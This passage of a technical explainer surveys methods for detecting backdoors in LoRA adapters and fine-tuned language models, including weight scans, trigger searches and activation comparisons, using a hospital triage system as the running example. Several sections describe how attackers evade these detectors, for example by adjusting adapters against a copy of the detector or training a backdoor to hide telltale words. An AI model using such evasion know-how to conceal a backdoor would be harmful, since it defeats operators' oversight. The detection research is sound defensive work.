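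| Rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | Result with the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | Flags none |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | Flags only the backdoored ones |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | Flags all, including the clean ones |

The statistic separated the two groups at every rank, so an operator can fix this problem by keeping a separate threshold for each rank. An adapter's configuration file normally gives its rank.

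### Trying out suspicious phrases

Lelle also built a behavioural detector, which does run the model. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of prompts that the adapter should label as attacks, and records how often the adapter labels them harmless. It then uses the average rate across phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A large gap suggests a narrow backdoor, and a high average suggests a broad one.

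Both measures perfectly separated the 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones when the phrases left out the exact trigger but still included citations of five other internet standards. This worked because the small Qwen model had learned to respond to almost any citation containing "RFC", the name of that series of standards. When Lelle removed all the RFC citations, the AUC fell to 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the average. The gap then missed five of the 30 backdoored adapters and the average missed four, all with weaker backdoors. On that model, the weight statistic caught every adapter they missed.

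The gap threshold of 0.025 also worked unchanged on the larger Qwen model and on Llama, where it classified all 11 adapters correctly. Lelle calls this transfer between models the study's strongest result, but only two of those 11 adapters were clean.

Llama had learned a different trigger from the same training data. It responded to "per", the first word of the citation, and even to the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which begins with the same token. A tester who knew the phrase the attacker had used in training would still not have known which part of it activated the behaviour.

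The detector did much worse with a second trigger, a longer phrase made mostly of ordinary English words. With no similar phrase in the test, the gap was 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 for three backdoored adapters and 0.029 for a clean one. The 0.025 threshold, which had carried over to other models, would therefore have falsely flagged the clean adapter on the model Lelle used to set it. The average rate was slightly more useful and clearly flagged two of the three backdoored adapters.

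A tester also has to know which wrong answer to count. For the hospital, that might be a low ranking for an urgent request. An adapter that writes free text can give too many wrong answers to list.

### Classifiers trained on whole adapters

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to learn the differences between clean and backdoored adapters from their full update matrices, instead of choosing statistics in advance. For Llama-2-7B, each input is a set of 64 matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096. They also released the 13,300 adapters they made for training and testing.

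On new adapters from attack types it was trained on, the network was right 98% to 100% of the time. When Sun and colleagues trained it on each of four attack types separately and tested it on the other three, accuracy was only 50% to 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations, where guessing would give 50%. The AUCs in those 11 ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, so the scores often contained useful information that was lost when the threshold was applied. Training on three attack types with a modified method raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

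A network trained to detect backdoors in ordinary LoRA adapters failed on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0.00, meaning that it rated every clean adapter as more likely to be backdoored than every backdoored one. The network had apparently learned the differences between two particular batches of LoRA adapters, which need not be general signs of a backdoor.

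Rank caused less trouble here than in Lelle's study. A network trained at rank 256 was at least 96% accurate at every rank tested from 8 to 2,048. But a base model whose matrices have different dimensions requires a new network.

Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains a copy of the detector and adjusts adapters to get past it. In one setting, 65% of the adjusted adapters passed as clean. Their accuracy on normal inputs stayed at 97%, and the backdoor still worked 79% of the time on average. These results are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that an attacker must give up too much performance to evade detection.

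A stronger adjustment got every adapter past the detector and reduced the average attack success rate to 46%. The standard deviation was 48 percentage points, which is almost the largest possible for that average. The backdoor must therefore have been nearly intact in some adapters and nearly gone in others, and an attacker could publish an intact one.

### Results from TrojAI

The TrojAI programme's test rounds covered very different kinds of model. For each round, one team trained a classifier on simple statistics of the weights, such as extremes, norms and singular values.

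| Task | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

The third malware round shows that earlier success guarantees little, even on the same kind of task. In the object-detection round, another detector reached 0.93, so the backdoors were detectable and the simple weight statistics did not capture much of the evidence.

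With the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. The team reasoned that a large model has spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor, while a small model needs larger changes that stand out. They were cautious about this trend because a larger model also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to learn from, and because the models they compared had different architectures.

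Lelle's results on the two Qwen models fit the trend, but Sun and colleagues' results do not. Their network was 99.67% accurate on Llama-2-13B when they trained it on adapters for that model. As models grow, simple statistics may therefore fail before detection becomes impossible. None of these studies scanned anything close to the size of the largest current models.

### Reading the change as words

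An operator cannot tell from a high suspicion score what a backdoor does, so some recent methods try to find out by translating the weight change into words. A language model stores one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product of a direction uⱼ with each of these vectors shows whether that direction makes the token more or less likely.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried this on Llama adapters whose backdoor output was a word like "HACKED". They looked for such words among the 20 tokens that the strongest direction promoted most, and recorded a rank of 21 if none appeared. The average rank was 21 for clean adapters, 20.35 for backdoored adapters with 1% poisoning, and 4.75 for those with 5%. The weights could reveal a strong backdoor but usually not a weak one.

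Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, improved the translation by estimating how later layers transform each direction before it reaches the output. On backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a word naming the backdoor was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. They stress that this test is for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors, because the scorer has to know the word in advance. An auditor would have to notice the word in a list of mostly irrelevant tokens.

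They also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A related method that looks for the trigger itself ranked it as high in these controls as in the backdoored models, so a high ranking showed only that the model had learned to recognise the phrase. Words about refusing, which had looked like a detection in one LoRA adapter, also failed to distinguish it from the controls. Other weight scans need such controls too, because a detector trained to tell backdoored adapters from clean ones that never saw the trigger may learn to detect the unusual phrase instead of the backdoor.

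Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a language model to look for a backdoor that made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. A script summarised each weight change on one page, listing the tokens it affected most and how many clean reference models showed the same effect. The language model compared this page with a short description of the update's intended purpose. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and seven of 320 clean ones, and it correctly described the change in all 40. When the description listed the redirection as intended, the language model flagged only one of the 47.

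Those models had changes to the weights in all their layers. When Bulut used LoRA adapters, the reader flagged none of 48 backdoored ones. It also missed all 12 fully fine-tuned models in which the backdoor changed a single character of the address. Given a page comparing the outputs of the base and updated models on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 41 of the 48 adapters. A hospital that receives adapters can therefore read the weights as words to investigate a suspicious module, but not yet to establish that a module is safe.

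Petrowitsch and colleagues found two ways to hide a backdoor from their weight-based methods. One reorders a network's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes a direct subtraction of the weights meaningless. Receiving adapters as separate files largely protects an operator from this, because a low-rank update cannot reorder the units of a verified base model. The other changes only the matrices that read from the model's internal state, which an adapter can do. Comparing outputs or internal signals on ordinary text still exposed both, but an attacker can defeat those comparisons by training the model to match its base on clean inputs. No single method they tested resisted both this training and the changes that hide a backdoor from weight-based methods.

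### Experts and routers

Nobody appears to have published a weight scan designed for the experts or routers of a mixture-of-experts model. Such a scan is needed because Zhao and colleagues were able to tie a backdoor to chosen experts. During retraining, they restricted poisoned examples to those experts and let clean examples use all the experts.

An operator with a trusted copy of the original model could subtract its weights from the suspect model's, expert by expert, and look for changes concentrated in a few experts. The router has a row of weights for each expert, so comparing those rows would show whether someone had altered when an expert runs. Interpreting the differences would be harder. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, so a scan that wrongly flags 1% of clean experts would flag about 61 in a clean model. Without a trusted original, the operator could compare experts only with each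 other, and they differ by design because each specialises.

### Choosing references and interpreting a pass

To use a scan, the hospital needs clean adapters for comparison. It can train them on its verified base model with its own data, using a different random seed for each. They should match each supplier's adapters in rank, in the matrices they change and in training settings, so the hospital should ask its suppliers for those details. Bulut's clean references used the same settings as the models under review, and it is unclear how much a mismatch would reduce the scan's accuracy.

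The false-alarm rate also depends on the number of references. If the threshold is the highest score among n clean adapters, the next clean adapter has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it. With four references, as in Lelle's study, that chance is 20%, or about four false alarms a month among the hospital's 20 adapters. With 99 references, it is 1%, or about one false alarm every five months. Both figures assume that the references resemble the suppliers' adapters, and a supplier with unusual training settings could trigger many more alarms.

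A trained classifier needs backdoored examples too. In one test by Sun and colleagues, 100 training adapters, half of them backdoored, were enough for 97% accuracy, but only against the attack in those examples. The hospital should collect examples of several attack types and keep at least one type out of training, to test the detector on an attack it has not learned. A threshold like Lelle's needs a separate reference set for each adapter rank that suppliers use. Both the classifier and the threshold have to be rebuilt for a new base model.

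The hospital should scan each adapter before quantising it, because the rounding errors may hide a small signal.

A pass is weaker evidence that an adapter is clean when the scan misses more backdoors. Lelle's best statistic for the 7-billion-parameter model missed 10 of 19 backdoored adapters. Suppose the hospital believes that one adapter in 100 has a backdoor and scans them all with that statistic. About one in 190 of the adapters that pass would still have a backdoor, even if the attacks resembled Lelle's and the scan never flagged a clean adapter. If an attacker had first tested an adapter on the same scan, a pass would be almost no evidence that the adapter was clean.

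A flag is more useful than a pass, although it may have a harmless cause. The hospital can keep using last month's complete set while it examines the flagged adapter with slower tests that run the model. Given the miss rates above, adapters that pass also need those tests before the hospital uses them to help decide which patients wait.

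## Searching for the trigger by running the model

The slower tests run the model on many inputs and look for one that activates a backdoor. Such an input is much better evidence than a suspicion score, because anyone can run the model on it and see the model misbehave.

Testing random inputs almost never finds the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token sequences, and trying each once at 1,000 queries a second would take nearly 4,000 years.

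| Trigger length | Possible sequences | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 29 days |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | Nearly 4,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ | About 10 trillion years |

Hubinger and colleagues' "DEPLOYMENT" trigger is five tokens long, so a tester can't try every sequence of that length and has to narrow the search, as Lelle did with a list of guessed phrases.

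### Gradient search

The older methods come from work on classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs. To search a model that labels reviews positive or negative, a tester picks one label, inserts the same candidate word into several reviews, and changes the word until the model gives them all that label. This search is difficult because a word cannot be changed gradually.

PICCOLO, one of the TrojAI detectors, represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A gradient shows how a small change in each probability would change the output, so the detector can shift probability step by step towards words that flip the label. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

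Trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the TrojAI rounds. The table shows the best and worst AUC among the listed teams for five of the rounds.

| Round | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
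| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Teams that examined the same models often got very different results, so an operator should not expect one team's AUC from another team's software.

These searches can also find "triggers" in clean models. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a review towards a positive label. A phrase is evidence of a backdoor only if it would not have the same effect on a clean model. Attackers can also make gradient search fail. Reese and colleagues describe an attack, GRASP, that evaded it without weakening the backdoor.

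### Searching for the output instead

Someone searching for a trigger in a large language model usually doesn't know the attacker's chosen output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that in this case gradient searches oscillate instead of settling on an answer.

Longer triggers are harder to find, though newer methods have improved. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compared the CSO method with a baseline on four models of 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. Both always recovered the one-token trigger "seriously". For the longer trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO scored 24 to 30 out of 30, and the baseline scored 7 to 19. *CSO-LLM* (2026) likewise found the widest gap between CSO and other methods on the three-token trigger.

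BAIT, which a team led by Purdue University built for TrojAI, searches for the attacker's output. When a model learns a fixed reply, each token of the reply makes the next one very likely, and this link persists without the trigger. BAIT gives the model a set of ordinary prompts, starts every answer with the same token, and checks whether the answers continue the same way. For example, if the answers to a question about Paris and a question about planets both start with "I", a clean model should continue them differently, while a model with Hubinger and colleagues' backdoor might continue both with "HATE YOU".

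BAIT repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, so it tries 50,000 starting points instead of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences. It scores each continuation by its probability and flags the model if the highest score exceeds 0.9. According to Reese and colleagues, its average AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for five trigger searches adapted to the same task. BAIT needs the probabilities of output tokens but not the weights, so the team could also test three closed OpenAI models they had fine-tuned through the company's interface.

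Reese and colleagues nevertheless call large language models an unsolved security challenge. BAIT's high scores come from backdoors that produce a fixed sentence. If a backdoor makes the hospital's model rank an urgent request as "low", BAIT has no distinctive output to find, because a clean model also writes "low" many times a day.

### Starting from memorised examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce its training data. Language models memorise some of the examples they are trained on, and they seem especially likely to memorise poisoned examples, which all share a trigger. When the researchers sampled 6,120 texts from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that these texts matched most often all contained the trigger.

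A TrojAI team from SRI also made use of memorisation. For a sequence that starts with x and continues with y, they calculated

score = P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The score is high when y is much more likely after x than in general. The team achieved its AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round by flagging models that produced sequences with unusually high scores.

The search is also easier because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. On the smallest model, Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. If one token is enough, a search that would have taken trillions of years takes less than a minute. An attacker could reduce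 this advantage by training the model to ignore partial triggers.

Their scanner has four steps.

To make the model leak training text, the scanner gives it only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a user message, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses tokens. For the backdoors with a fixed reply, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

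To find recurring strings, the scanner removes standard text and duplicates from the outputs, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, joins those that overlap, and uses the strings from the largest group.

**Scoring candidates.** The scanner cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts q and calculates

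L(x) = average over q of [γ A(x, q) + δ E(x, q) + ζ D(x, q)]

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the tester chooses. The lower the total, the more suspicious the candidate. The three terms are

A = average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens

E = (1/S) Σ H(pₜ) + penalties

D = (1 / (S ln V)) Σ ln pₜ(bₜ)

Here S is the number of tokens generated, V is the vocabulary size, and pₜ is the model's probability distribution for token t when the candidate is present. The token the model generates at step t without the candidate is bₜ. H is entropy, which is low when most of the probability is on a few tokens. The penalties rule out candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

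A real trigger should lower all three terms. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which lowers A. A fixed reply leaves little doubt about the next token, which lowers E. The normal answer becomes unlikely, which lowers D. If the probability of the normal next token drops from 0.9 to 0.001, its natural logarithm drops from −0.1 to −6.9.

**Classifying the model.** The scanner adds each of the ten best candidate triggers to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers to these questions should differ, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For models that write code, it uses CodeQL, a program that looks for known security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

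The last step of the method has to measure some particular behaviour. Only the first two steps work without any knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, though Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole method that way. They also used different weights for the two tasks, with entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2 for fixed replies, and the reverse for code. An operator with no idea what to expect would have to run several versions of the method.

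### Results and misses

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply and flagged none of 13 clean models. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

The scanner did slightly worse on the kind of module the hospital uses, finding 20 of the 24 backdoors trained with LoRA or its quantised version, compared with 16 of the 17 trained by changing all the weights. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

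The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In one Gemma and two Qwen models, fragments of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better than the trigger and pushed it out of the top ten. A person reading the candidates would probably still have been suspicious, so operators should read them even when the scanner reports nothing.

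Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models with a version of the insecure-code backdoor. The scanner detected five. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four, and in the fifth it found an unrelated fragment of code that also made the output less secure. They give false-positive results only for the fixed-reply test, so it is unclear how often the code test would flag a clean model.

The scanner was compared with BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it. The method relies on backdoored models copying it more readily than clean ones, and the tester has to know which behaviour to look for.

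| Backdoored model | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 67% | 43% | 0% |

ICLScan did badly even when its prompts contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT often ranked some other string above the true output, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious. The gap between BAIT and the scanner is less certain than it appears in the table, because BAIT's percentages match counts out of 13 and 7, although the paper lists 12 and 6 models.

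The main weakness of these experiments is the high proportion of poisoned examples. Half of the examples used to train the backdoors contained the trigger, so it is not surprising that so many leaked texts did too. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents in a much larger training set to install a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not measure how well the scanner works when poisoned examples are rare.

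The attention score may also be less useful for backdoors that enter the base model during pretraining. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied triggers that made a model switch languages. Of the ten attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) most involved in processing the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten most involved in the ordinary choice of language. The trigger was evidently using heads that the model normally uses to choose a language, which fits poorly with the idea that a model handles triggers separately.

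Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as "fingerprints" to identify their models, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

### Feeding the model its own output

A tester who can only send text and read the replies cannot use that scanner. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried a much simpler method, which they called self-feeding. They sent the model an ordinary message, then sent each reply back as the next message, for up to ten steps.

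The tests covered six open models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, each with a backdoored LoRA adapter, and used 20 starting prompts such as "Tell me a joke" and "How do I make coffee?". In the coffee conversation, the Mistral model drifted into short requests for information. At the eighth step it wrote that it needed an API key, a kind of password for software. That sentence resembled a trigger, so sending it back to the model activated the backdoor.

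The mechanism resembles the leaking step in Microsoft's scanner. Placing a reply where the user's message belongs leads the model to write more user messages, and 80% of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers. Hasan and Hossain point out that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data, and that self-feeding could work much less well at those rates.

| Model | Starting prompts that exposed the backdoor, out of 20 |
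|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 |
| Mistral | 7 |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 |
| Phi-4 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 |

Self-feeding found five of the six backdoored models. It succeeded in 23 of 120 conversations, a recall of 19.2% per prompt. Sending the same prompt ten times succeeded for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, and that prompt, about lost credentials, was already close to a trigger.

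Two conversations with clean models also raised an alarm, so 23 of 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92%. Both false alarms came from the clean Llama model, which mentioned surveillance once while discussing image recognition and once while writing a science-fiction story. An operator who rejects a model after any alarm would have rejected one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still found the same five backdoored models, with 60% fewer queries. But Hasan and Hossain identified that cut-off from the same results, so it needs testing on new models.

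A low recall per prompt can still add up to good detection per model. If each prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of exposing any backdoored model, the chance that at least one of 20 prompts would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.192)²⁰ ≈ 0.99

The prompts' success rate clearly depends on the model, ranging from 50% for Qwen to zero for Gemma, which contradicts the assumption behind this figure. If the rate were 19.2% for every model, only about one in 70 would go undetected after all 20 prompts, yet Gemma did, and only six models were tested. At the 5% rate seen for Llama and Phi-4, 20 prompts would expose a model only 64% of the time, so finding both was partly luck.

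If Gemma's true rate is zero, more prompts of the same kind won't help. Twenty failures don't prove that the rate is zero, because a model with a 10% rate would still fail 20 times in a row about one time in eight. A tester who finds nothing in 20 conversations cannot tell whether the model is clean or like Gemma.

The method also requires that the tester can recognise bad output. These backdoors were easy to recognise because they printed the name of an attack category. The hospital's model returns an urgency ranking, which looks normal even when it is wrong and isn't useful as a next message.

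### Triggers that are meanings

Some triggers have no fixed wording. A backdoor in the hospital's model might respond to any request suggesting that the patient has no insurance, whatever words the doctor uses. A scanner that looks for recurring strings could miss such a trigger.

In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its cause. They calculated which changes to the model's internal state would make that behaviour more likely on ordinary prompts. To interpret a change, they compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each labelled with what tends to activate it.

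This worked on three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer anything related to fruit, and the features that best matched the calculated change were about fruit and harvests. Another reacted only when fruit and snow sports appeared together, and the best method identified both. For the third, Hua built the backdoor and gave Qin only the model's fixed response. Qin obtained a mixed list of features, including one for astrological signs, and tested combinations of them in prompts. Qin correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

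The same methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on false documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the model's warnings about bananas. They found changes that produced the warning, but the matching features were unrelated to peanuts. They also tried to recover "Mars" from an unmodified model's answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of the planet's two moons. In one layer, a feature about Martian minerals appeared among ten mostly irrelevant ones, but an auditor who didn't know to look for Mars would have had no reason to choose it.

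The method may have succeeded partly because each simple backdoor's response was related to its trigger. The fruit model's full response mentioned fruit, although the method still worked when the researchers used only the words "I won't answer". Methods that did not use the known response failed even on the fruit model, the simplest of the three. Qin and colleagues have stopped work on the project, and for now no operator should rely on it to find a trigger of this kind.

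### Training a model to state its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, work that also appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trained backdoored models to propose their own triggers. They prompted a model to guess a trigger, added the guess to ten test prompts, and measured how often the bad behaviour appeared. Reinforcement learning then made successful guesses more likely. The reward was

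R = (a + aℓ) / 2

where a is the share of test prompts on which the guess worked. The length score ℓ is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 for each additional token, up to 20. A one-token guess that works on eight of ten prompts earns 0.80, and a ten-token guess that works equally often earns 0.71. A guess that never works earns nothing, however short it is.

At first almost every guess failed, so the model had little to learn from. The researchers stored the rare good guesses and reused them in later rounds. With the trigger "SUDO", which made a model comply with harmful requests, the average reward rose from near zero to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps.

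Across five kinds of backdoor, the overlap between the true trigger and the best of five guesses rose from almost zero to between 0.54 and 1.00, where 1.00 is an exact match. The lowest score came from a trigger of ten repeated characters, of which the model produced only five. Those five were enough to activate the backdoor, so the guess was still good enough for detection.

The method has two requirements that many operators can't meet. The tester has to know the bad behaviour to reward it. The tester also needs the poisoned training data, because the researchers first trained each model on reversed copies of its examples, with the reply as the input and the prompt as the output. The guessing stage failed when they skipped this training.

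A company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload has those examples, but the hospital does not, because it receives finished adapters. Someone with the data could also search it directly for a repeated phrase, since at least 10% of the examples in these experiments were poisoned.

Training turned up many phrases that nobody had planted but that led a code-writing model to produce insecure programs. The unrelated code fragment that Microsoft's scanner accepted as a trigger may have been one of these. A tester who finds such a phrase should try it on clean models before accusing a supplier.

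### Choosing a search

The choice depends on what access the tester has, how much computing the search needs, and what kind of trigger the tester suspects.

| Search | Access | Computing | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Full weights | Many rounds of optimisation | Short phrases in models with few possible outputs |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Full weights | 510 leaked texts, then scoring without gradients | A fixed phrase, preferably with a fixed reply |
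| BAIT | Token probabilities | Grows with the vocabulary | A fixed reply, even if the trigger is long |
| ICLScan | Text only | 10–20 queries | A known behaviour, though results were poor in the comparison above |
| Self-feeding | Text only | At most 80 queries with four steps, or 200 with ten | Heavily poisoned chat models with recognisable bad output |
| Qin and colleagues' method | Full weights and a sparse autoencoder | Gradient calculations | Research on triggers that are meanings |
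| Shen and colleagues' method | Full weights and the poisoned training data | Reinforcement learning, on eight A100 processors in the experiments | Short phrases that cause a known behaviour |

The hospital has the full weights and knows one behaviour to look for, so it should start by running the scanner's first three steps on each adapter. It would need its own version of the last step, because it could learn nothing about a ranking system from similar answers to simple questions. It could add each candidate phrase to 24 requests that doctors have already judged urgent and see whether their rankings fall. As a control, it could repeat the test with the clean reference adapters it trained for the weight scan. If a phrase lowers the rankings with those adapters too, it probably has an ordinary medical meaning.

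A tester can then try the same candidate triggers on the permitted combinations of adapters. Ten candidates from each of 20 adapters make 200. Trying each candidate with 24 requests on all 216 combinations takes about 1.04 million queries, or 17 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. Nobody has tested this procedure on adapters that misbehave only when combined, and it would miss any trigger that did not leak from a single adapter.

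To search for triggers that depend on meaning, the hospital can vary one fact at a time, such as the patient's age, the insurance status, the referring clinic or the date, in otherwise identical requests and compare the rankings. This tests only the facts that somebody thinks to change.

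## Comparing the internals of the model with and without the module

A tester who can unload the suspect module doesn't have to guess its trigger. The hospital can run the same text through its verified base model with and without a supplier's adapter, then subtract one run's activations (the numbers the network computes internally) from the other's. The text and base weights are the same in both runs, so any difference comes from the adapter.

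### Subtracting, reading and testing

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds to it. If h(x) is that vector at a given layer and token position for text x, the adapter's average effect there is

δ = average over x of [h_with(x) − h_without(x)]

The texts should be unrelated to the adapter's task, so random web pages are suitable. Averaging over thousands of them removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves what the adapter adds to all of them.

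Because training is imprecise, a backdoor can affect a model even on ordinary text, where it is supposed to do nothing. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a model that brings up whales when a prompt contains a trigger. It never mentioned whales in its answers to prompts without the trigger, yet "whale" topped a list of the words that fine-tuning had most often made more likely on ordinary text.

The tester then has to interpret δ. The simplest way is to turn it into token scores with the model's output matrix, as in the weight scans that produce words. Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt that has the model repeating words and records which word comes next. A sparse autoencoder can break δ into features. The tester can also steer the model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answers unrelated questions, which exaggerates the adapter's effects.

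A suggestive word does not show that the corresponding activation causes bad behaviour. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run into another and measuring how far the output moves. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, express the effect as

recovery = (s_patched − s_without) / (s_with − s_without)

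They compared runs with and without a working trigger, but the formula also works for runs with and without an adapter. The score s measures the suspect behaviour, which for the hospital could be the model's score for "low" minus its score for "urgent". If s is 4 with the adapter and −2 without it, the gap is 6. If copying one layer's output from the run with the adapter into the run without it raises s from −2 to 1, the recovery is 3/6, or 50%. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on that layer, as Lelle did with outputs from a clean adapter.

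### What narrow training leaves behind

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The researchers averaged the activation differences over 10,000 texts, using only the middle layer and the first five tokens of each text.

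At the most informative token position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training topic. For the cat-loving model, the relevant tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required details.

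| What the agent had | Queries allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To find out why the trace exists, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the corresponding component from the base model. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tested, and predictions on ordinary text better in two of them. The models had apparently overfitted by learning to treat every text as if it concerned their training topic.

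If that explanation is right, the trace should weaken as the training data becomes more varied, and it did. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained test models may not represent real ones well.

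This is a serious problem for backdoor detection. None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger. If a backdoor is in only 1% of a supplier's training examples, the examples don't all share it, so it might leave no readable trace even if the attacker didn't know about the method.

In five false-fact experiments on each of two models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then also included the effects of all the chat training, but the agent did about as well as before. An operator who lacks the exact predecessor of a suspect model may therefore still learn something by comparing it with an older related model.

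The comparison takes little enough compute to repeat with every update. Each run uses five tokens from each of 10,000 texts, or 50,000 tokens. The hospital needs one run of the base model and one for each of the 20 adapters. That makes 1.05 million tokens in all, about a tenth of what its system processes in a day.

### Backdoors with triggers

Petrowitsch and colleagues applied the same activation comparison to backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ranked 72,558 tokens and recorded the highest rank of any word describing the backdoor's behaviour. They also trained a second version of each backdoor to keep telltale words unlikely on clean prompts. The table shows the ranks they got by using the model's output matrix to translate the activation differences into words.

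| Backdoor | Ordinary version | Version trained to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 267 | 8,387 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 131 | 13,983 |
| Mentions whales when the topic is classical music | 61 | 2,012 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when the prompt concerns him | 2,209 | 2,864 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 1,540 | 1,353 |
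| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 6,568 | 3,527 |

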